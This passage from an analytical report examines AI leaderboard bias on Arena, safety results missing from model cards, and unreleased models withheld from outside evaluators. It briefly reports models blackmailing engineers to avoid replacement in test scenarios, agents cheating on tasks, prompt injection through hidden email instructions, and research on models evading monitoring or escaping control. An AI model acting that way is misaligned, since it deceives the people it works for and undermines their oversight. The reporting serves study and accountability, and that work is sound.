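| Benefit of Arena data | Up to 112% | Not measured on live votes |

The two estimates of the gain measure different things. Arena simulated identical submissions, so its 11-point gain was all luck. Singh and colleagues' disputed simulation assumed that the variants' true scores differed, so most of its gain came from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. In the previous section's example with 27 variants, selection raised the published score by 52 points, of which only 3 were luck. The bias can therefore be small even when the total gain is large.

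Arena's organisers correctly point out in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the disputed simulation's result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose, so it should not be read as a 100-point bias. The total gain still matters to readers comparing developers that tested different numbers of variants.

Arena also argued that the bias from luck quickly disappears as users cast new votes. As the previous section showed, this is true only if the site stops counting the votes cast before the selection.

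The disagreement over who could test privately is harder to settle. Arena wrote that larger companies submit more variants because they develop more models. It also pointed out that Cohere had tested two to three times as many pre-release models as companies such as xAI and OpenAI. This counts against the idea that Arena simply favoured the largest developers, although some of Cohere's entries were part of the researchers' own experiments.

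Singh and colleagues inferred that only some developers knew about the private testing option, because Meta, Google and Amazon used it heavily and academic groups apparently did not use it at all. This pattern does not prove unequal treatment, since academic groups may have had fewer variants to test or may not have wanted to test them in private. But even if the option was open to everyone, it could still have favoured the developers who knew about it.

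Arena's reply supports part of the criticism. Its policy had covered pre-release testing since March 2024, so the practice was not secret. But Arena promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants. A developer that had read the earlier policy might therefore have known about pre-release testing without realising that it could test 27 models.

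The figures for open models use different definitions. The researchers' 8.8% covers only models with fully open-source licences. Arena's 40.9% also includes models such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download but whose licences impose restrictions. Both figures can be correct, but the lower one would understate how many models on the leaderboard are available for download.

Arena wrote in its first public response, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." This rule is meant to stop a developer from attaching one variant's score to another model, as happened with Maverick. It does not address the central complaint, because a developer can still test 27 variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. Willison made the same objection and asked Arena to show how many variants a developer had tested, along with their scores.

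### Sampling, removal and access to data

The study also described three other advantages, which would exist even if every developer tested only one variant.

Arena showed some models much more often than others. In the researchers' sample, the highest share of a day's battles that a single model appeared in was about 34% for Google and OpenAI, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. These figures are rough because each comes from only 100 to 152 battles, and using each developer's highest daily rate tends to overstate how often its models appeared. The gap is still far too large to be chance. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

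A model that appears in more battles gets a more precise score, and its developer gets more conversations to learn from, but appearing more often does not in itself raise the model's expected score. In July 2025 Arena revised its weighting scheme to give less weight to kinds of battle that occur frequently. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this widened the uncertainty ranges and produced more ties. The change addresses the effect of unequal sampling on scores but does not give developers equal access to data.

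Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Private variants add to the imbalance. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Past prompts can also help a developer prepare for future ones, because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

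The 112% improvement claimed in the study is the relative increase in win rate on ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, in the training experiment described earlier. It does not show how much the model would have gained in live votes. The paper's original abstract described the gain as "on the arena distribution", but the conference version names ArenaHard.

Arena also removed old models without notice. Its public code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged 10 or fewer battles during about seven weeks in March and April 2025. Including official retirements, Arena removed 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. The differences between these rates were much smaller than the differences in sampling.

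Removing a model can change how the remaining models rank if users' requests change over time. The researchers simulated four models in 2,000 battles, with one type of task dominating the first half and another the second. When they removed one model halfway through, the final ranking changed because the removed model's results came almost entirely from the first type of task. The simulation shows that this effect is possible, but does not measure how much it affected Arena's real rankings. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its current policy includes a public list of them.

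### Arena's rules as of April 2026

Arena's current policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, addresses the Maverick problem. Arena can list a model shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena finds that the two versions differ, it removes the model until it can test the released version. The developer must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

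These rules would have given Arena clear grounds to remove the experimental Maverick. They are easiest to enforce for downloadable models, because outsiders can compare the released version with the one on Arena. For closed models, Arena has to rely more on what the developer tells it.

The rules also allow the tested model and the public product to differ in ways other than their weights. When Arena tests a public model, the developer can choose a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. A developer could use this prompt to encourage the style of answer that Arena voters prefer, and the policy does not require developers to use the same prompt in their public products.

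Arena also marks a model's score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the label once it has collected enough new votes. This policy is broader than the plan Arena announced in 2025, which applied only to developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel. However, the policy no longer specifies how many votes are enough, and it does not specify whether votes from before the release still count.

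Arena has discarded older votes at least once. On 12 July 2026, according to its changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason. If Arena discarded older votes for every model chosen from private tests, luck in the selection would no longer inflate the model's score.

Developers cannot stop Arena from testing a public model, but they can withdraw an unreleased one. The policy now explicitly allows them to test multiple variants, subject to Arena's capacity. It sets no fixed limit and does not require Arena to publish the number of variants or their scores. A developer could therefore still test 27 variants, release the best one and keep the other 26 results private, as long as the released model was the version tested.

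Unreleased models can take part in up to 80% of the site's battles. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Arena shares conversation data from private tests with the developers to help them improve their models, so a developer can benefit from testing even a variant it never releases.

The changelog covers July 2025 to 26 October 2026. It lists the introduction of the preliminary label on 18 September 2025, about five months after the dispute began, but lists no change to the rules on private testing after April 2026. This is weak evidence that the rules have stayed the same since then, because the changelog does not list the policy update of 30 April 2026 either. The date on the policy itself is better evidence.

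## Safety test results missing from model cards

Developers enter variants on Arena because a high rating helps them sell a model. Safety test results rarely do. Some tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by giving useful advice on making a biological weapon, and a high score on these is bad for the developer. Others measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests or resists manipulation, but few customers choose a model because it scores well on these.

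A bad test result can prompt regulators to step in, and several developers have promised in their own safety policies to add protections if tests show a dangerous ability. Developers face few consequences for withholding a result unless a law or a large customer demands it. Companies in other industries have also been tempted to hide bad results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, describes how the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

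A missing safety result is harder to interpret than a missing coding score. If a developer leaves out a coding benchmark, readers will naturally suspect that its model did poorly. If it leaves out a bioweapons test, the model may have done alarmingly well, the developer may never have run the test, or it may think the details would help an attacker. Even a published low score is ambiguous because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, the model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or safeguards may have blocked the answers.

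### How much developers publish

In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the review, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the models (3.6%). For nine models (1.1%), the result was available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to them.

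The review measures disclosure rather than testing, because companies may have run tests without publishing them. It also counts every release, and the 857 models from nine companies can hardly all be flagships. A developer that tested its main model carefully but released 20 small variants without separate results would score poorly. The early years also lower the figure if safety reporting was rarer then. None of this explains the timing of publication, though. For 22 of the 31 models, the developer had a result it was willing to publish, but readers apparently could not see it on launch day.

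Some Chinese test results are public without the models' names. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, released safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. Customers can't use anonymous results to choose between models, although such results can show that a problem exists.

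*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company discloses a particular kind of information. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of that fall may reflect stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's summary of its findings, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to meet. They also added four companies, including the two that tied for last place. But stricter scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because IBM and Writer improved under the new rules while Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they had published before.

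Taking part in the index is voluntary. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, but in 2025 only 30% did. The researchers compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, so that they could not avoid a score by declining to take part. These six were probably still not assessed on equal terms, because companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Those that reported for themselves may be more open, or they may simply have known where to find the relevant documents.

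The index gives little evidence that Chinese companies disclose less than others. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both well above the American companies xAI and Midjourney. Mistral, the only European company, was in the bottom group with those two. The total scores are a poor measure of safety test disclosure, however, because many of the indicators cover other matters, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose some evaluation of risks but give too little detail for an outsider to repeat it.

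Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, reports that almost all leading developers publish capability scores but report few results on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar concerns. According to the trade publication AI News, most of the cells in the chapter's table of such benchmarks are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model gives useful answers to harmful requests.

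That table shows that readers can seldom compare two models on the same safety test. A developer with an empty cell may still have published safety results, because many developers design their own tests and the table covers only named public benchmarks. The same problem appeared in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, where five of the six alignment rows had no score for any rival. Matrix completion is also less useful for these columns because they contain few published scores.

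*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most popular downloadable models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields devoted to safety. Those fields often held only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't describe how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Popularity made almost no difference, which suggests that user demand does little to improve the cards.

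This 75.2% is not directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%. A card with a general warning could count towards the higher figure, but only a test result for a specific model counted towards the lower one. Chae and colleagues also looked only at popular downloads from many countries, while SemiAnalysis tried to cover nine companies' releases over almost six years. A fair comparison of Chinese and Western developers would need to apply the same rules to both and use models of similar importance and age.

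### Four different gaps

Reviews like these record that a result is missing or incomplete, but the gap can arise in four ways, each with a different remedy.

A test result may be missing from a model card because the developer did not run the test. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic said it did not run its own tests for chemical weapons risks because it was prioritizing biological risks. Readers may disagree with that choice, but they know that no result is being withheld. A one-sentence explanation like this is much more useful to them than leaving out the test without comment.

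A developer may disclose that a test took place but keep the result private. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and that the company does not publish the results.

When a developer reports no results for a safety test, readers sometimes can't tell whether it skipped the test or kept the results to itself. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and noted that the developer had reported no results on benchmarks for agent security. These test whether someone can take control of a model that is carrying out tasks for a user, for example by hiding instructions in an email. CAISI ran its own tests and gave readers those results, but they didn't show whether Z.ai had also tested the model for agent security.

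A developer may also publish a result without the detail needed to interpret it. OpenAI's system card for its o3 model included a score on ProtocolQA, a FutureHouse benchmark about laboratory procedures, but OpenAI had changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but warn that outsiders can't understand them without good documentation. Guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice questions and almost none on open-ended ones, so a score of 50% indicates more ability on the open-ended version. Comparing o3's score with another model's score on the original test would make o3 look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

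Finally, a developer may publish safety test results after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Meanwhile, a Google manager told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and was holding back the card because the release was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

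A delay of three or six weeks matters because most public comparisons of a new model appear in its first days. A late card also lets the developer see what outside testers find before deciding what to include. If the developer has updated the model since launch, the results may describe a version that the first customers never used. For downloadable models, a delay can do lasting damage because the developer can't take back copies that people already have.

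Developers release some models without a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Two days later it released o3, a stronger model, with a full system card. OpenAI's reason is partly sound, because a weaker model should be less able to help with a weapon. But safety tests also measure how a model behaves, and a weaker model doesn't necessarily behave better.

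### How publishing a bad result can backfire

Developers that publish safety test results also risk bad publicity, as happened with the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported that when the model learned, in a fictional scenario, that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair, it often threatened to reveal the affair. The finding made headlines around the world, and almost all of them were about Claude.

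A month later, Anthropic researchers gave a similar scenario to models from several companies. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. The researchers designed the artificial scenario to leave the models few other options, so the rates do not predict behavior in ordinary use. But they show that the problem was common to models from several companies. News coverage in May had made it look like one company's problem, and GPT-4.1, which had no system card, had attracted no such headlines.

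The same mistake can occur more systematically in a ranking. Suppose three developers could each run the same 20 safety tests. The figures below are invented.

| Developer | Tests its model would fail | Passes published | Failures published | Failures as a share of published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| B | 8 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | None published |

A has the safest model and publishes everything, but a ranking by the number of published failures puts C first, B second and A last, the reverse of their true order of safety. Ranking by the share of published results that are failures doesn't improve A's position, because B left out six of its eight failures and only two of its passes. If customers or politicians rely on either ranking, A would benefit from publishing less next time.

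Counting every unpublished test as a failure would give A 4 failures, B 10 and C 20. That order is correct, but the method would double C's true number and count any test C never ran as a failure. It is fairer to report the range of possible failures, which is exactly 4 for A, 2 to 10 for B and 0 to 20 for C. These ranges can't determine who is safest, but they prevent C from ranking first because it published no results.

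Thorough testing can also make a model look less safe. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model. The tests covered four malicious tasks, with attacks delivered through emails, calendar events or documents. For each combination, CAISI picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured its success on a different set to avoid overstating the success rate. A developer that tried a single weak attack on the same model would probably report a much lower rate, and a careless reader would conclude that the model was safer.

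The AI Index chapter reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the safety benchmark AILuminate in normal use, but every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to get around the safeguards. A developer that published only the normal-use rating would look better than a rival that published both.

Transparency indices avoid this penalty by giving credit for disclosure whatever the result, but a reader may mistake a high score for a sign of safety. IBM's 95 means that it disclosed almost everything the researchers asked about, not that its models are safer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It is best to grade openness and safety separately, so that disclosing an alarming result raises the openness grade and lowers the safety grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does something like this, with separate grades for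 risk assessment and information sharing.

Separate grades may not be enough to change developers' behaviour. Wan and colleagues observe that five of the largest American developers all scored in the middle of their index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and they may score well because business customers ask more questions before they buy. If so, requests from large customers could do more than rankings to get safety results published.

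### Details that are dangerous to publish

Publishing safety test results could help people cause harm, which gives developers a reason to withhold them that rarely applies to ordinary benchmarks. A full report on a bioweapons test could include the questions, the model's best answers and the prompts that got past its safeguards, which together could amount to instructions. Even the score can be hazardous, because an attacker could use it to choose a model. The danger is greatest for downloadable models, whose developers can't monitor how people use them.

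McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer in this position should omit the sensitive details from the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. For the statement to be very useful, the body should at least confirm that it saw the full results and say whether they support the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's arrangement for nuclear risks partly does this, because a government agency with the right expertise does the testing, but readers of the system card still can't tell whether the agency was satisfied.

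Most of what a reader needs to know would be of little use to an attacker. Drawing on the reporting standard's checklist, a developer could nearly always publish:

- whether it ran the test, when it did so, and how long it had to study the results before release
- the exact version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were switched on
- the number and type of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and the margin of error
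- how human experts did on the same questions, if any took them
- what result would have caused concern, whether it set that level in advance, and whether the model reached it
- any serious disagreement about what the results meant

The checklist also includes an example question with the model's answer, which would help readers judge how demanding the test was. Publishing one is riskier, but a developer could use a harmless question of similar difficulty. If an exact score would attract attackers, the developer could report only whether the model had crossed the level of concern. Readers then couldn't distinguish a model just below that level from one far below it, but they would have the result that matters most for the decision to release.

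Readers can also use the list to judge a developer's claim that test details must stay secret. The danger of publishing them can justify withholding the questions, the answers and sometimes the score, but not hiding whether the developer ran the test or waiting until six weeks after launch to disclose it.

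## Models withheld from outside evaluators

Until a model goes on sale, the developer largely decides who can test it, which limits the tests a model card can cover. The developer can keep the model for its own staff, sell it only to approved customers, or refuse an evaluator early access. Even when outsiders test a model, they or the developer may keep the results private. How much the public can find out differs in each case.

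| What the public lacks | Example from late 2026 | What it can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The internal OpenAI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Whatever achievements the developer announces |
| Permission to buy the model | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, sold only to approved organisations | Results from approved testers, and tests of a public version with stronger safeguards |
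| Independent tests before release | New models that the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep from British testers | Anything a paying customer can measure after launch |
| The test results | US government reviews of unreleased models | Sometimes, that a review took place |

One model can belong in several rows. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved customers and did not give the British government's testers early access to it.

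### How unreleased models affect leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks models that people can use, though readers often treat it as a ranking of the companies behind them. Sites such as Arena leave out models that aren't close to release, so a developer's top entry is only a lower bound on what the developer can do.

The gap between a developer's best public model and its best internal one is usually unknown, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a rough idea of it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, recorded observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September. On tasks with checkable answers, METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so for at least 47 days it had a clearly stronger model than Fable 5.1 that could not appear on public leaderboards. Anthropic may have spent part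 of that time finishing the model, since METR tested an early snapshot.

At the pace Ho and colleagues measured in 2025, capability improves by about 0.07 units in 47 days, which is about a third of the range across the ten best models in their data. If progress has sped up since then, the same delay hides a larger improvement.

Delays change the order of a leaderboard only if developers differ in how long they wait. Suppose two developers finish equally good models at the same time and improve at the 2025 pace. If the first releases its models after one month and the second after four, the second will appear about 0.14 units behind on the leaderboard.

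Some internal models have no public name. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, refers to one of the models it covers only as "Model 2". METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic used the label "Model 3 Early" for the snapshot of Mythos 5.2. Readers could not match that label to a product until METR explained it four days later.

In late 2026, the public knew of other internal models mainly through their mathematical results. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) described the six papers in which an OpenAI model settled a major open problem in topology. In October, Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof for her paper with Josh Alman, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science.

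A correct proof shows that a model can solve a problem at least once, but not how many other problems it failed to solve, how much computing power it used, or how well it would do ordinary office work. Developers also choose which successes to announce. Comparing companies by their announced proofs is therefore even less reliable than comparing them by the benchmarks they choose to report, because a benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a score that counts failures.

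A leaderboard can also omit the best version of a model that a developer has announced. Meta introduced Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full in October 2026. By November, Artificial Analysis had published a score of 44 for Muse Wonder on its Intelligence Index, but that score does not apply to the Full version. Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, but its 21-point lead is over Meta's second-best model.

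Outside evaluators can compare internal models if developers cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. It didn't publish a ranking and wrote that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

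### One model with two levels of safeguards

A restricted model complicates comparisons even when a version of it is on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, which refuses certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors.

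An earlier version had broader safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 didn't respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry, and gave deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Benchmarks in these fields therefore measure the model and its safeguards together.

Suppose a model could answer 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but its safeguards block a quarter of the questions at random. If the scorer counts refusals as wrong answers, the model will score 60%. That figure is accurate for someone who can only buy the public version, but it underestimates what an approved customer could do with the restricted version, or what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

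Changes to safeguards can also look like changes in ability. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. They also let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. If Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 on a security benchmark, some of the gain may come from answering requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked.

The public can still see independent test results for a model whose sale is restricted. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* although Anthropic had not put the model on general sale. The institute found continued improvement on security puzzles and a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. These results became public because Anthropic gave one outside tester access and the tester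 could publish.

### The British access dispute

The institute can't demand the same access to every model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), which credits the Financial Times with the story, reports that this had never happened with an Anthropic model. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

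Anthropic gave another outside evaluator, METR, access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before release, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). But METR studied whether the model could speed up AI research, while the British institute had tested an earlier Mythos model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest models yet in cybersecurity, so an independent test by the British institute would have been especially useful.

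On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was existing policy for every new frontier model. On 25 September an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

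The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed the request. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

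The evidence for these events varies in strength.

| Claim | Best evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access | Confirmed |
| The decision worried British officials | Unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| The White House asked both companies to wait for US review | Unnamed US and British officials, speaking to different outlets | Well supported, but not on the record |
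| Both companies withheld the models released on 22 September | Press reports based on the request | Not established |
| The US reversed the request | The Telegraph's report and Narayan's public statement | On the record from Britain only |
| The institute tested Mythos 5.2 before release | The institute's results, published in December | Confirmed |

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the 22 September releases as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. A request to withhold models doesn't prove that a company hadn't already shared them, so it is unclear from the public evidence what happened with Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. METR did test Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026).

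It is also unclear whether the White House caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. A policy covering every frontier model would explain the decision, but Business Matters reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, when the same policy should have applied. Perhaps US officials had finished with Astra sooner, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

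Anthropic had another reason to be careful about sharing models abroad. Over the summer, the Trump administration had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos because of concerns that users could get past its safeguards. Given these possible explanations, the lack of a British test is poor evidence that Anthropic expected a bad result.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's most powerful models, lasting at least 40 days counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

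The institute's access later resumed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's own tests of unreleased models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, lists Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra among the models tested. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It also tested a newer model, code-named DERWENT, and did not disclose its developer.

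### Government tests without public comparison

DERWENT's results are anonymous, like CAICT's ratings of Chinese models, so they can't help customers choose between products. The institute had already left models unnamed in the summer of 2026, when it reported an incident involving Mythos 5 but didn't name the other five models in the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anonymity may make developers more willing to share unreleased models, but it also protects developers whose models did badly.

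The US government has disclosed less about how its reviews work. The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release, and that the White House wanted its own officials to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern in early September about the administration's unpublished framework for AI security.

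The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also reportedly asked for models to go to US testers first.

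These reviews may still make people safer. Officials can repair vulnerable systems before a model goes on sale, and a developer can fix faults that the testers find. Publishing detailed results could help attackers. But "reviewed by the US government" is almost useless for comparing the safety of models if customers don't know what the government tested, what would have counted as a failure or how many models failed.

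Government testers can choose to publish results that name the model, as CAISI did for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If the US government regularly published its tests of Chinese models but not its tests of American models, the public record would be lopsided even if every published result were accurate. A Chinese model could look worse than an American model with the same weakness because only the Chinese model's results were public.

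### Testing a public model without permission

Once a model is on general sale, an evaluator can test it as an ordinary customer. The security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026 to publish its own safety tests. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

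A developer would have little reason to put a cheating rate of 62.8% in a launch announcement, but it cannot remove the figure from an outside tester's leaderboard, where readers can compare all the models on the same scenarios. The tester still chooses the scenarios and models, so independence from developers doesn't guarantee a representative test. Other evaluators can at least buy the same models and try to repeat the results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

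A paying customer's tests come too late to affect the decision to release the model, and usually too late for the first wave of news coverage. They also reveal less about why a model behaves as it does. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that users could adjust how much those models reasoned but could not see the raw chain of thought. An evaluator in that position can count how often an agent cheats but has less evidence of whether it does so knowingly.

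Customers also can't switch off the safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's computers. They can try to get around the safeguards, but a failed attempt doesn't show what the model would do without them. The British institute could study Mythos 5.2 directly because it had a version with the safeguards off. Downloadable models are an exception, since anyone with enough computing power can run them privately and modify them.

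Customers also lack access to the developer's records, which can matter more than another round of testing. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other models. Baack and colleagues found only slightly more benchmarks in 11 developers' announcements in all of 2025. A single developer can therefore hold a large number of results and can share them with an outsider when it chooses.

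AI developers could use contracts to stop customers from publishing independent benchmark results without permission. Database companies have long done this with licence terms called DeWitt clauses, named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow.

An evaluator has to check the terms for the service it uses, because the same model may be sold under several contracts. Anthropic, for example, sold Fable 5 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each seller can set its own conditions. Contract terms have not stopped Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Gray Swan from publishing scores for leading developers' models, including unflattering ones. A small research group without a lawyer might still be more cautious about publishing a bad result.

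### What evaluators accept in return for access

Evaluators have to negotiate with a developer for more access than its customers get, and the developer can ask for some control over what they publish. METR is unusually open about the terms of its access, which changed several times in 2026.

| METR publication | What companies could do | What METR says happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Withdraw without public notice, and redact or anonymise their private information | Companies had some supporting details removed |
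| Summaries of tests on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |
| October review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes |
| November review of Anthropic's assessment of automated research | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that this had happened | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |

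METR acknowledges that any participant in the Frontier Risk Report could have left partway through for any reason, and the terms allowed them to do so silently. This creates the same problem as private testing on Arena. The report covers four companies, and readers would see the same four if a fifth had taken part, seen an alarming private assessment and left. There is no public evidence that this happened.

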